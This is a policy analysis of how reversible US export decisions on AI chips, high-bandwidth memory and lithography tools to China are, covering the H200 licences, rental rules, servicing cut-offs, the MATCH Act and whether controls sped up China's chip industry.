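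New chips overtake old ones well before the old ones wear out. The H200 became available in the second quarter of 2024. Sales of Hopper, the H200's generation, peaked around the end of that year and then fell sharply as American customers moved to the next generation, Blackwell. By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia was selling the generation after that, Vera Rubin, which brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on the market (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). In the same quarter, licensed sales to China were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue.

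According to CNAS, American compute has historically grown about threefold a year. Suppose China received a single batch of chips equal to 10% of all American compute. If that growth continued, the batch would equal 3.3% of the American total after one year, 1.1% after two and 0.4% after three. CNAS accepts that a fixed quantity of exports would therefore matter less over time, but expects some harm to remain.

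How much the harm from a sale fades as the chips age depends on the kind of harm. If the danger is that China overtakes the United States, it fades quickly, because the batch's share of total compute shrinks fast. But the absolute amount of computation matters more if the danger is that someone builds a system capable of a particular kind of attack, and an H200 does as much computation in its fourth year as in its first. It may even become more dangerous with age, since developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing. The H200 also becomes obsolete more slowly in China than in America, because its owners there cannot legally replace it with a Blackwell.

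Ageing also increases the loss from waiting. In the licence example, the late sale gains only 6 because the chips are older by then. A government that held back the H200 for two more years might find few buyers at any price.

Some results of a sale outlast the chips. CNAS judged in January 2026 that the cap allowed enough compute to train models that matched or exceeded the best American models of the time. A company that has trained such a model can copy it onto other machines, including Chinese-made ones, or publish it for anyone to download. Newer models will overtake it, but nobody can remove it from circulation. Engineers who have learned to run a cluster of 100,000 chips can also apply that knowledge to whatever hardware comes next.

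Once the chips in an ordinary sale have been delivered, a government could probably undo almost none of the harm, far less than 35%. The chips' ageing reduces the harm if transformative AI comes late, but not if it comes within a year or two.

### What a way back costs

A government could instead arrange the deal to keep more control, but it would usually earn less, because buyers pay less for something they might lose. In the licence example, each unit of income the government gives up raises the share of harm it must be able to undo by about 13 percentage points.

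| Gain from the arrangement | Share of harm the government must be able to undo for it to beat waiting |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 9 | 48% |
| 8 | 61% |
| 7 | 75% |
| 6 | 88% |

At a gain of 5.1, even an arrangement that let the government undo all of the harm would only equal waiting.

### Renting access from abroad

A provider of rented chips can cut off a customer's access but cannot take back models the customer has already downloaded, so the case for renting depends on when the harm occurs. Cutting off access could prevent far more than 48% of the harm if most of it would come from running very capable systems after the warning, but would prevent almost none if the harm would come from one model that the customer finished training the month before.

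The provider bears much of the cost of a cut-off because it has paid for the machines and must find another user. Renting can also give the customer better hardware than a sale would. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that no one could legally ship to them.

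The November rule closed most of that route for large customers. Morrison Foerster explain that it also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that buys chips for local customers needs a licence to transfer them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it wasn't a party to the original export. Data centres that already had such customers "face future export restrictions" if they miss the 90-day deadline for a licence. That penalty deters only providers that want to buy more American chips, though most large providers probably do.

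The two rules of 2026 fit poorly with the aim of keeping decisions reversible. The January rule made it possible to sell chips for use inside China, where they are hardest to recover, and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres elsewhere. The November rule then restricted rental from third countries, where access is easiest to end. There are other reasons for this pattern. Renters could use newer chips than the H200, and McGuire notes that keeping Chinese firms from running American chips abroad protects American cloud companies from competition. But he adds that this restriction leaves all the exported chips inside China, available for training AI and other sensitive uses.

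### Licences in instalments

BIS could also license a sale in stages and review each stage before approving the next. It needs no new law for this, since every licence already covers a fixed quantity and BIS can make a licence valid for less than the usual four years. The regulations allow temporary exports, for which the owner must apply again if it decides not to bring the goods back, but this arrangement depends on the holder's cooperation.

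Delivering chips in instalments limits how many have already been delivered when a problem emerges, though it does not help recover those chips. In the H200 sale, slow deliveries had the same effect by accident, as most of the approved chips had not left when worrying facts about some buyers came out.

A government can also learn things from a first instalment that it couldn't learn by waiting. Suppose the 0.15 in the licence example is the chance that the buyer will pass the chips to its army, and the government can find this out only by delivering some. Selling everything at once is worth 2.5. If the government instead sells a tenth of the batch now, and the rest a year later if the buyer hasn't passed the first chips to its army, the expected value is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 5.1 = 4.84.

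Selling chips in stages assumes that the government can reliably judge a buyer by how it handles the first delivery. A buyer that knows about the test can follow the rules until the last shipment arrives, so the government would mainly catch careless buyers. The government also learns nothing from a trial shipment about when transformative AI will come. Chip companies bear most of the cost, because a buyer planning a data centre for 100,000 chips will pay less if it can be sure of only 10,000, and may turn to another supplier.

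### Location checks

A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to a signal from a server whose position is known. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the signal and the signed reply together take no more than 10 milliseconds over fibre, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since network congestion could have caused the delay.

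CNAS suggests that BIS could require such checks, but the nine certifications in the January rule do not include one. Nvidia already has location software for some newer chips, so extending it would probably cost little compared with the price of the hardware.

A location check would help most with a chip sold to Malaysia that later turns up in China. It helps less with an H200 that the government has licensed for China, because knowing only the country does not show whether the chip is in a commercial or a military data centre. Even an exact address would not identify a user who connects over the internet. A location check can give officials a reason to stop the next shipment, but it cannot recover chips already delivered, so it is more useful when chips are delivered in instalments than in one large shipment.

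### Chips that need permission to run

The most ambitious idea is to allow exports only of chips with a security feature that lets the seller withdraw permission to use them after delivery. A chip could be designed to run at full speed only with a valid digital permit from its maker, renewed every few months. If the maker stopped issuing permits, the chip would slow down or stop, even in a building that American inspectors couldn't enter.

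The lock would not take back trained models, and it might not work. The owner has the chip and could spend years trying to defeat the lock. Anyone who stole the maker's signing key could issue false permits, and disrupting the permit system could shut down the chips of customers who had done nothing wrong. Buyers would know this and pay less. Suppose that 60% of the harm would come from using the chips after the warning, and the lock has a 70% chance of holding. The government could then expect to undo 42% of the harm. Selling would be better than waiting if the gain from the sale stayed at 10, but not if the lock lowered it to 9.

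By late 2026, American policy was far from making chip sales reversible. Nvidia says it cannot switch off its chips remotely, and the security conditions in the January rule concern the buyer's building and its screening of customers. The rule also gives chipmakers no reason to develop a lock, because it covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. A company that designed a new chip with a working lock would still face a presumption of denial.

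## Are sales of memory and chipmaking tools harder to undo?

A country that cannot buy enough finished AI chips can try to make its own, for which it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking tools. How hard it is to undo a sale or ban of any of these products depends on how fast it takes effect, how fast a government can stop it, and what remains afterwards. A common view is that sales of finished chips are the easiest to undo and sales of tools the hardest, with memory in between, because chips age quickly while a tool can make new ones for many years. This ranking may not hold, because a tool depends on its maker for repairs more than a chip does.

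### What the memory ban covers

An AI processor with slow memory sits idle until its data arrives. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* points out that no company running data centres with 100,000 such chips could afford to leave them idle 90% of the time. Every advanced AI chip therefore comes with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, has estimated that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

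The American controls of 2022 and 2023 covered AI processors but did not restrict most HBM sales. Huawei, which designs China's Ascend AI chips, kept buying its HBM abroad, mostly from Samsung. Since December 2024, BIS has required a licence, with a presumption of denial, to sell advanced HBM to anyone in China or to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere else.

The rule restricts memory by its bandwidth density, which is the data a stack can deliver per second divided by its area. CSIS gives the limit as 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. HBM2, which dates from 2016, falls below the limit, and Chinese firms may still buy it directly from the maker for purposes other than AI. Every later generation exceeds the limit. The rule covers Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron. BIS also restricted machines for making the vertical wiring inside an HBM stack.

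The limits on HBM shipments were still in force in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026). They are somewhat inconsistent with the H200 decision, because each H200 contains HBM3E, a recent type of HBM that BIS would normally refuse to let Samsung sell separately to Huawei.

### Stopping memory and using up the stock

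Exports of HBM are easy to stop because only three companies make it at scale, but buyers can keep building chips with the HBM they already have.

Huawei's stockpile of processor dies put off most of the effect of American sanctions for about a year. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites reports that Huawei shipped 800,000 AI chips in 2025. Most of them used dies that TSMC had made and that Huawei had imported before the sanctions took effect. That stock was not running out until 2026.

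Huawei does not publish how much HBM it holds, but the same shipments roughly indicate how much foreign memory it has had. Assuming four to eight stacks per chip, 800,000 chips needed 3.2 to 6.4 million stacks. Nearly all of these must have come from abroad, because no Chinese maker had HBM in volume even in late November 2026 (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Huawei either bought them before the ban or obtained them despite it. It now ships its own HBM without naming a source, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is using up old stock or has found a new supplier.

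A stack of memory adds no computing power until someone packages it with a processor. If the American government regrets allowing the sale of memory that hasn't yet been packaged, it can still restrict the processors, or the tools for making and packaging them. Once the memory is inside a chip, it stays in use for as long as the chip does, and those restrictions can no longer prevent its use, just as they can't after the sale of a finished chip.

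The ban also matters less if Chinese firms learn to make HBM themselves. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's leading memory maker, has begun producing HBM3E in small quantities. In October 2026 CXMT sent engineering samples to the Chinese chip designers T-Head and Cambricon. According to EconoTimes, CXMT's yield (the share of its output that works) is 20% to 30%, compared with roughly 70% at SK Hynix. At 25%, CXMT has to start 2.8 times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones.

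CXMT has a second plan in case HBM proves too hard to make without the restricted tools. According to *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026), the company is moving into custom memory with a three-dimensional design. If either approach works at scale, Chinese chip designers would no longer need foreign memory, though Washington could still halt shipments of it immediately.

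### Two kinds of lithography machine

Tools make up 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new modern fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide from IAPS, a Washington research institute. Lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, are among the hardest tools for China to replace.

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and mirrors guide it onto the wafer. Only ASML makes these machines, which cost $150 million to $400 million each. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML sell them to China.

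That ban left nothing to undo, because it came before Chinese fabs had any EUV machines to fall back on. In 2019 China's best processors were two generations behind those of the leading manufacturers. By November 2025 they were three behind, according to McGuire (2025), a former White House official who testified to a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation*. He said that China still could not make chips better than the 7-nanometre generation at scale. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations.)

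Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a much longer wavelength, 193 nanometres. In the immersion version, a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. Fabs can print still finer patterns by multi-patterning, which splits a pattern into coarser ones and prints them in turn on the same layer. SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way by 2022. But the method is wasteful. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's next process, at 5 nanometres, costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and has yields as low as 20%.

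Dutch rules still allow ASML to sell China some immersion machines. Chinese firms bought 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 they bought about 90, which was 70% of all the immersion machines ASML sold that year.

### What a tool leaves behind

A finished chip provides a fixed amount of computing power and needs replacing when it wears out. A lithography machine helps make the replacements. The model that Chinese fabs mostly bought in 2024 can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year if it runs nonstop.

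Sales of chipmaking tools are slow to take effect. A fab has to install the machine, combine it with dozens of other kinds and raise the yield before it has any chips to sell. Machine purchases surged in 2024, but Huawei's plans for 2026 depend partly on fabs that have yet to start up. A buyer of finished chips can use them as soon as it has a data centre ready.

SMIC's engineers also learned multi-patterning by running ASML's equipment, and they will keep that skill if the equipment breaks down. They can apply it to Chinese machines too. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, SMIC has been testing an immersion machine designed for the 28-nanometre generation to see whether multi-patterning can take it to 7 nanometres or even 5.

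The owner of a tool may also try to copy it, although this is very difficult. McGuire cites reporting that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably produce nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which were first sold in 2004. ASML's chief executive has said China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. An owner who studies a finished AI chip learns something about its design, but cannot make copies without a fab.

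### Stopping the sale of a tool

American officials can quickly stop sales of American chipmaking tools. In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA that immediately barred them from selling equipment to several facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, describes such letters as the department's usual way to halt sales to a particular customer quickly.

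The letters did not bind ASML or Tokyo Electron. When only American firms have to stop selling, foreign competitors can take their place. McGuire cites a congressional investigation which found that from 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms were barred from selling to, while their total revenue from China grew by 50%.

Getting allies to agree takes time, which buyers can use to stock up. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal deal on lithography in January 2023, but according to Fedasiuk and Torres, the Dutch did not fully extend their controls to advanced immersion machines until September 2024. By their count, Chinese firms had about two years to stockpile after the first American controls. The United States can ban sales of American tools by letter, while a ban on memory requires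 three companies to cooperate. To ban immersion machines, it must either get the Dutch and Japanese governments to agree or be willing to override them.

### Servicing as a way back

Immersion lithography machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work inside Chinese fabs. It also provides software updates and training. Governments can therefore limit the use of a machine after its sale by restricting this service. They don't have the same control over a chip like the H200, which needs very little from Nvidia once it is running.

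Since October 2022, the United States has barred Americans from servicing equipment at China's advanced fabs. American companies stopped both visits and remote support there. Three years later, SMIC's most advanced fab, SMIC South, was still running and had expanded.

McGuire attributes this largely to Dutch and Japanese suppliers, whose engineers were still working at SMIC and Huawei sites when he testified. Smuggling may also have helped, since industry sources told CSIS that SMIC and others had obtained American equipment and components through shell companies. The American withdrawal shows that a fab can survive for years without some of its suppliers, but it is little evidence of what would happen if all of them left together.

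There are only predictions of what would happen to China's DUV machines if ASML stopped servicing them. McGuire thinks China "likely could not continue to operate" them without ASML. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) claims that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years". Neither gives a measured running time, which would depend on how many spare parts the fabs had stored and how much of the servicing their own engineers had learned to do. A fab that expects a cut-off has good reason to stockpile parts and train its engineers.

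A cut-off could also do lasting damage. @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years' experience in the field, argues in *Lithography War* that a cut-off would leave China with about 350 immersion machines, worth more than $25 billion, to take apart and study. Chinese toolmakers would also gain access to the data the machines generate, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the fabs cannot currently see. The engineer calls this "an irreversible catastrophe" and thinks Washington should wait, because the chips China makes on these machines will become obsolete anyway.

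The machines are already in China, and an owner could physically dismantle one today. The prospect of losing ASML's support deters owners from doing so, but that deterrent disappears once the support is withdrawn. Even a toolmaker that understands every part of an immersion machine still has to manufacture those parts, and China's equipment industry is starting from far behind. The engineer's argument is therefore a good reason to expect withdrawing support to work only once, but a weaker reason to expect China to be building equivalent machines soon afterwards.

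Withdrawing service also can't be fully reversed. If ASML's engineers returned after two years, their customers might have learned to manage without them.

### The MATCH Act

Congress has been considering the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026 that would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking tools. Within 60 days of enactment, American officials would have to list the tools that China cannot get elsewhere and the fabs that matter most. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would extend American controls to that country's exports. It would also require licences for servicing equipment at the listed fabs and refuse them as a matter of policy.

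The department has a legal basis for this. Under the rules of December 2024, a foreign tool can fall under American jurisdiction if it contains even one chip made with American equipment, and in practice every tool does. BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, in the hope that they would tighten their own rules. The Act would in effect end the exemption for any country that did not.

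The text would let Commerce lift the controls on an ally that adopted equivalent ones, and would require it to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened or dropped its own. On paper, the controls would therefore be easy to lift and restore.

The waiting period is harder to reconcile with that aim. Officials could extend the 150 days once, by up to 90 days, if they reported what they had done to prevent stockpiling. At the 2024 rate of 90 machines a year, Chinese firms could receive about 37 more immersion machines in 150 days and about 59 in 240. ASML may not be able to deliver that fast, but buyers would have a strong incentive to request it.

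Lawmakers have softened the bill since April. They dropped a nationwide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep, smooth features into silicon, and removed the blanket presumption that officials would refuse servicing licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*, which cites Reuters. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the version negotiators prepared for the annual defence bill, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not be banned from doing so.

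The softer version is better for keeping options open. Officials could let ASML keep servicing the machines for now and refuse permission later if they learned something alarming. But Chinese fabs would know this and would prepare for a refusal as they would for a ban.

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "disproportionate and unacceptable", as Faisal (2026) reports in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

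On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the measure to the defence bill. He was the last committee chairman whose approval it needed. Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the measure too broad and that Congress might put it off until the following year. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to argue against the measure.

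### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Samsung and SK Hynix make memory in China, in fabs equipped with the tools that the Act would restrict. The Senate text exempts these fabs from the countrywide controls. The exemption covers any fab that exists when the Act becomes law, as long as the company that owns and runs it and that company's ultimate parent are both headquartered outside China and the other countries of concern.

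These plants differ from SMIC's in who controls the machines. Washington can pressure Samsung through its business elsewhere, including its purchases of American tools for its fabs in South Korea, but has much less to offer SMIC or threaten it with. If Samsung sold a plant to a Chinese company, the exemption would lapse, but the machines would stay in the plant. The Chinese government could also try to take control of a plant in a crisis. A waiver for a foreign-owned fab is therefore easier to undo than a sale to a Chinese-owned one, as long as the foreign owner keeps control.

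### One year's sales compared

The figures below are rough estimates of how much computing power a year's sales of each input would give China, and for how long. Computing power is measured in Nvidia H200s.

CNAS estimates that the January 2026 rule caps sales of finished chips at the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. Memory sales can add computing power only to the extent that China has processors to pair with the memory. CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026, so memory for a year's production would add at most that much.

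The effect of selling tools is harder to measure, because it depends on what else limits Chinese production. A low estimate starts from China's actual output. The 90 immersion machines that Chinese firms bought in 2024 are about a quarter of the 350 in operation. If they account for a quarter of the year's output, they produce the equivalent of about 100,000 H200s a year.

A high estimate is that 90 machines could make chips equivalent to 3 million H200s a year. Running without a break, the machines could make 216 million exposures a year. Fedasiuk and Torres say that a 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which must be doubled or quadrupled on an immersion machine. That makes roughly 90 to 120 exposures per wafer, or about 2 million finished wafers a year. If the machines run half the time, each wafer holds 60 large processor dies, and one die in five works,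 they would produce 12 million working dies a year. The estimate treats each die as worth a quarter of an H200.

| One year's sales | Running in year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 890,000 | 890,000 | 890,000 | 0 |
| Memory | 390,000 | 390,000 | 390,000 | 0 |
| Tools, low estimate | 100,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Tools, high estimate | 3 million | 9 million | 15 million | 15 million |

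The table rests on these assumptions:

- Every chip runs for five years and then stops.
- Tools work for ten years with normal servicing, and both they and the memory yield chips from the first year, which flatters them.
- China would have no other memory for the chips in the second row.
- A quarter of an H200 per die comes from dividing CNAS's forecast of 390,000 H200s by Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies for 2026.
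- The running time, the dies per wafer and the ten-year life are round numbers chosen for the example. The yield is the one Fedasiuk and Torres give for SMIC's 5-nanometre process.

The two estimates for tools differ by a factor of 30. The high one implies that China's whole fleet of tools could make about 47 million dies a year, while Huawei is aiming for 1.6 million. Many of the machines make ordinary chips for cars and phones, and AI chips also need memory, packaging and other tools that are in short supply. The low estimate is therefore closer to present conditions, while the high one shows what the same machines might do if China overcame those shortages and put AI chips first.

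On the low estimate, finished chips give China more computing power than tools in each of the first five years, but their lifetime totals are nearly equal. The chips provide 890,000 H200s for five years, or 4.45 million chip-years. The tools make a million H200s over ten years, each lasting five years, or 5 million chip-years. Memory provides about 2 million chip-years.

Adding these figures together could count the same chip twice, because a processor made on an immersion machine needs HBM before anyone can use it for AI.

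### Is the usual ranking right?

Chipmaking tools belong at the bottom of the ranking if it is based on how long a sale's effects last when nobody intervenes. In year 10 of the table, only the tools are still adding anything. They are also the hardest to stop before delivery, since a ban may need the agreement of allies that have their own companies to protect.

After delivery, sales of chipmaking tools can be easier to undo than sales of finished chips. The government in the licence example must be able to undo 35% of the harm, and with finished chips it can undo far less than that. Suppose instead that it cuts off servicing for chipmaking tools at the end of year 3, and the tools stop working a year later. They will have made the equivalent of 400,000 H200s instead of a million, so if the harm is proportional to the number of chips made, the cut-off prevents 60% of it. If the tools could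 run for three years without servicing, the cut-off would still prevent 40%.

That calculation assumes the cut-off works. To reach the 35% threshold, the cut-off needs at least a 58% chance of success if the machines would stop after one year, and about an 88% chance if they would last three. Someone who trusts McGuire's judgement might accept the first figure, but anyone who expects Chinese engineers to take over the maintenance, or the Dutch government to refuse, would not.

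The result also changes if the harm comes soon after the warning. In year 5, the machines' output would amount to 400,000 H200s in operation instead of 500,000, a reduction of only 20%, because withdrawing servicing can stop the production of future chips but doesn't affect those already in data centres.

Whether memory belongs in the middle also depends on what else the buyer has. A government can make stored memory less useful by restricting processors and tools, whereas it can do less about a delivered H200. But if the buyer has plenty of processors and is short only of HBM, it will turn a shipment of memory into finished chips within months, and the sale is then as hard to undo as a chip sale.

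How far the sale of one input can be undone therefore depends on which other inputs the government still controls. As long as Chinese firms lack HBM, the United States can limit the AI chips they make on machines ASML has already delivered. If CXMT raises its yields and output far enough, those machines will become more dangerous even if no one sells China another tool.

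## Does refusing to sell also have permanent effects?

In the licence example, a government that waits loses only 4 units if the chips prove harmless, because the buyer still wants them a year later. A real buyer may spend that year finding another supplier or building its own factories. The seller loses income it could have spent on research, and allies who joined the ban may tire of it. If these effects last, refusing to sell is also partly irreversible, and the government can't keep every choice open by waiting.

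### Two irreversible steps in climate policy

Economists faced this problem when they applied the theory of waiting to global warming. Lasting changes to the climate are a reason to cut emissions early, while spending that can't be recovered is a reason to cut them later. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) develops a theory of how these two effects oppose each other.

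A small change in the numbers can decide which effect is larger. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example with an invented pollutant. A policy that ends all emissions costs $2 billion, which nobody can recover. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and a government that has waited will act only if it is $30. If 2% of the pollutant breaks down each year, waiting saves an average of $1.330 billion in policy costs and the extra pollution does $1.243 billion of damage, so waiting is better by $87 million. If only 1% breaks down each year, the damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and acting immediately is better by $162 million.

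Many economists had expected the prospect of better information to justify deeper cuts in emissions now, just as it justifies leaving a wild valley undeveloped. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the standard mathematical conditions that would guarantee this. The working-paper version also included a model based on climate data. For most of the values tried, it showed that a government that expects to learn more should cut emissions less today. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher) argues that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised. Theory alone cannot settle which irreversibility matters more, because that depends on how long the damage lasts and how much of the money spent on cutting emissions is lost for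 good.

Delay can sometimes have permanent effects. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes lakes where nutrients from sewage feed algae and drive out the trout. The trout eventually recover if a town treats its sewage early enough, but if it waits too long, another species may take their place, and the trout stay away even after the water is clean. A chip company that leaves a market runs a similar risk, because a competitor may win its customers and keep them after the ban ends.

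### What a lasting refusal does to the licence example

Suppose the buyer finds other suppliers during the year, so that a late sale gains 2 instead of 6. Waiting is then worth 0.85 × 2 = 1.7, less than the 2.5 from selling now. A late sale would have to gain about 2.9 for waiting to break even. If a late sale would still gain 6 but might fall through completely, the government should sell now when the chance of losing the sale is above about 51%.

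Refusing to sell can also do damage if it makes the buyer's industry independent sooner than a sale would have. That damage reduces the value of waiting, whether or not a sale follows. The value of selling now is 2.5, and the table gives the value of waiting for several combinations.

| Gain from a late sale | No lasting damage from refusing | Lasting damage of 1 | Lasting damage of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
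| 6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Neither effect has to be very large. Selling now is slightly better if a late sale gains 4 and refusing does lasting damage of 1. But the danger from the chips still matters. If a late sale gains 2 and refusing does no other damage, selling now is better only while the probability of transformative AI coming soon is below about 17%. The example assumes 15%, so a government with a slightly higher estimate would still wait.

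The two losses require different evidence. If the buyer will have its own chips next year, a late sale will bring in little, regardless of why the buyer has them. But lasting damage counts against a refusal only if the refusal caused it. If China would have built the same industry at the same speed anyway, selling would not have prevented the damage.

### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

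ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that cutting off American chips gave Chinese companies both a stronger reason to replace them and a larger market for the replacements. TSMC was making Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in Taiwan in 2019. After the American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better version there. ITIF also lists the Chinese state's investment funds for the chip industry: 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024.

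The Huawei example is weaker than it looks, because most of the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025 still used dies that TSMC had made. The first fund came years before the controls, so the state was already spending heavily before them. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. This faster growth fits ITIF's argument, but three funds are too few to establish a trend.

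CSIS defends the controls in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which covers chipmaking tools and uses data up to 2024. China adopted a national plan to make its own chips in 2006. A 2015 roadmap added targets for tools, including Chinese-made EUV lithography machines before 2030. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the American controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. CSIS adds that China came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them, although the United States did not restrict exports of that equipment.

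This shows that the controls did not create the ambition. They may have strengthened it, and CSIS accepts that they did. In April 2018 the United States barred sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. The following year the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American products from its supply chain, although no significant American controls applied to it at the time. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full-time. CSIS responds that wanting to replace foreign tools is different from being able to, and that the later controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts and expertise.

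CSIS also finds that the big foreign toolmakers kept growing in China. In every year from 2016 to 2024, the revenue of the three largest American firms grew faster in China than elsewhere. CSIS thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese fabs were stockpiling before the next round of controls. Some of those sales would otherwise have come later, so the growth is poor evidence that the toolmakers kept their customers. In July 2024 the heads of two toolmakers told investors to expect Chinese orders to fall, since the fabs were struggling to absorb what they had bought.

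Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes the controls on different grounds, arguing that Chinese AI labs respond to chip shortages by finding ways to need fewer chips. Its example is DeepSeek, which built highly competitive models through better memory management and synthetic data. Engineers would still know these methods after the controls ended. But the methods give China a smaller advantage than a new factory would, because DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download and study.

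### What Chinese output shows

Chinese chip production is still small. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

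Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory should shrink to 11 times as Chinese production grows, while its advantage per gigabyte should rise to nine times. Multiplying the two figures puts Nvidia's total output at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could make in a year until at least 2028.

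Chinese chips are already useful for inference, which means running a finished model for users. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 handles substantial live traffic for one of its models. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for these chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Some are training on Chinese hardware anyway. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors, a claim Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

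None of this shows how fast China would have moved without the controls. A ban on Nvidia chips sends more customers to Huawei, but because of the memory shortage, Huawei can't make enough chips for the customers it already has. In the short run, a ban on finished chips therefore probably does little to raise Chinese output, and lifting the ban would do little to lower it. The ban affects output later, because secure demand encourages investment.

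Controls on tools and memory have the opposite effect, because they make that investment less productive. ITIF supports allied controls on advanced tools for this reason, arguing that it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". The United States has restricted chips, memory and tools together, so figures for Chinese output show only the combined effect. A country that banned only the chips and still sold the tools would probably do far more to build up a rival industry.

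### Telling the effect from the trend

Suppose China will become self-sufficient in AI chips in 2034, but would have done so in 2036 without any controls. The controls then did damage by bringing self-sufficiency forward two years, and critics who blame them for China's whole chip industry overstate that damage. If China would have become self-sufficient in 2032 without controls, the controls have delayed it, even though China's desire for self-sufficiency grew. These dates are invented, and nobody can observe what would have happened without controls.

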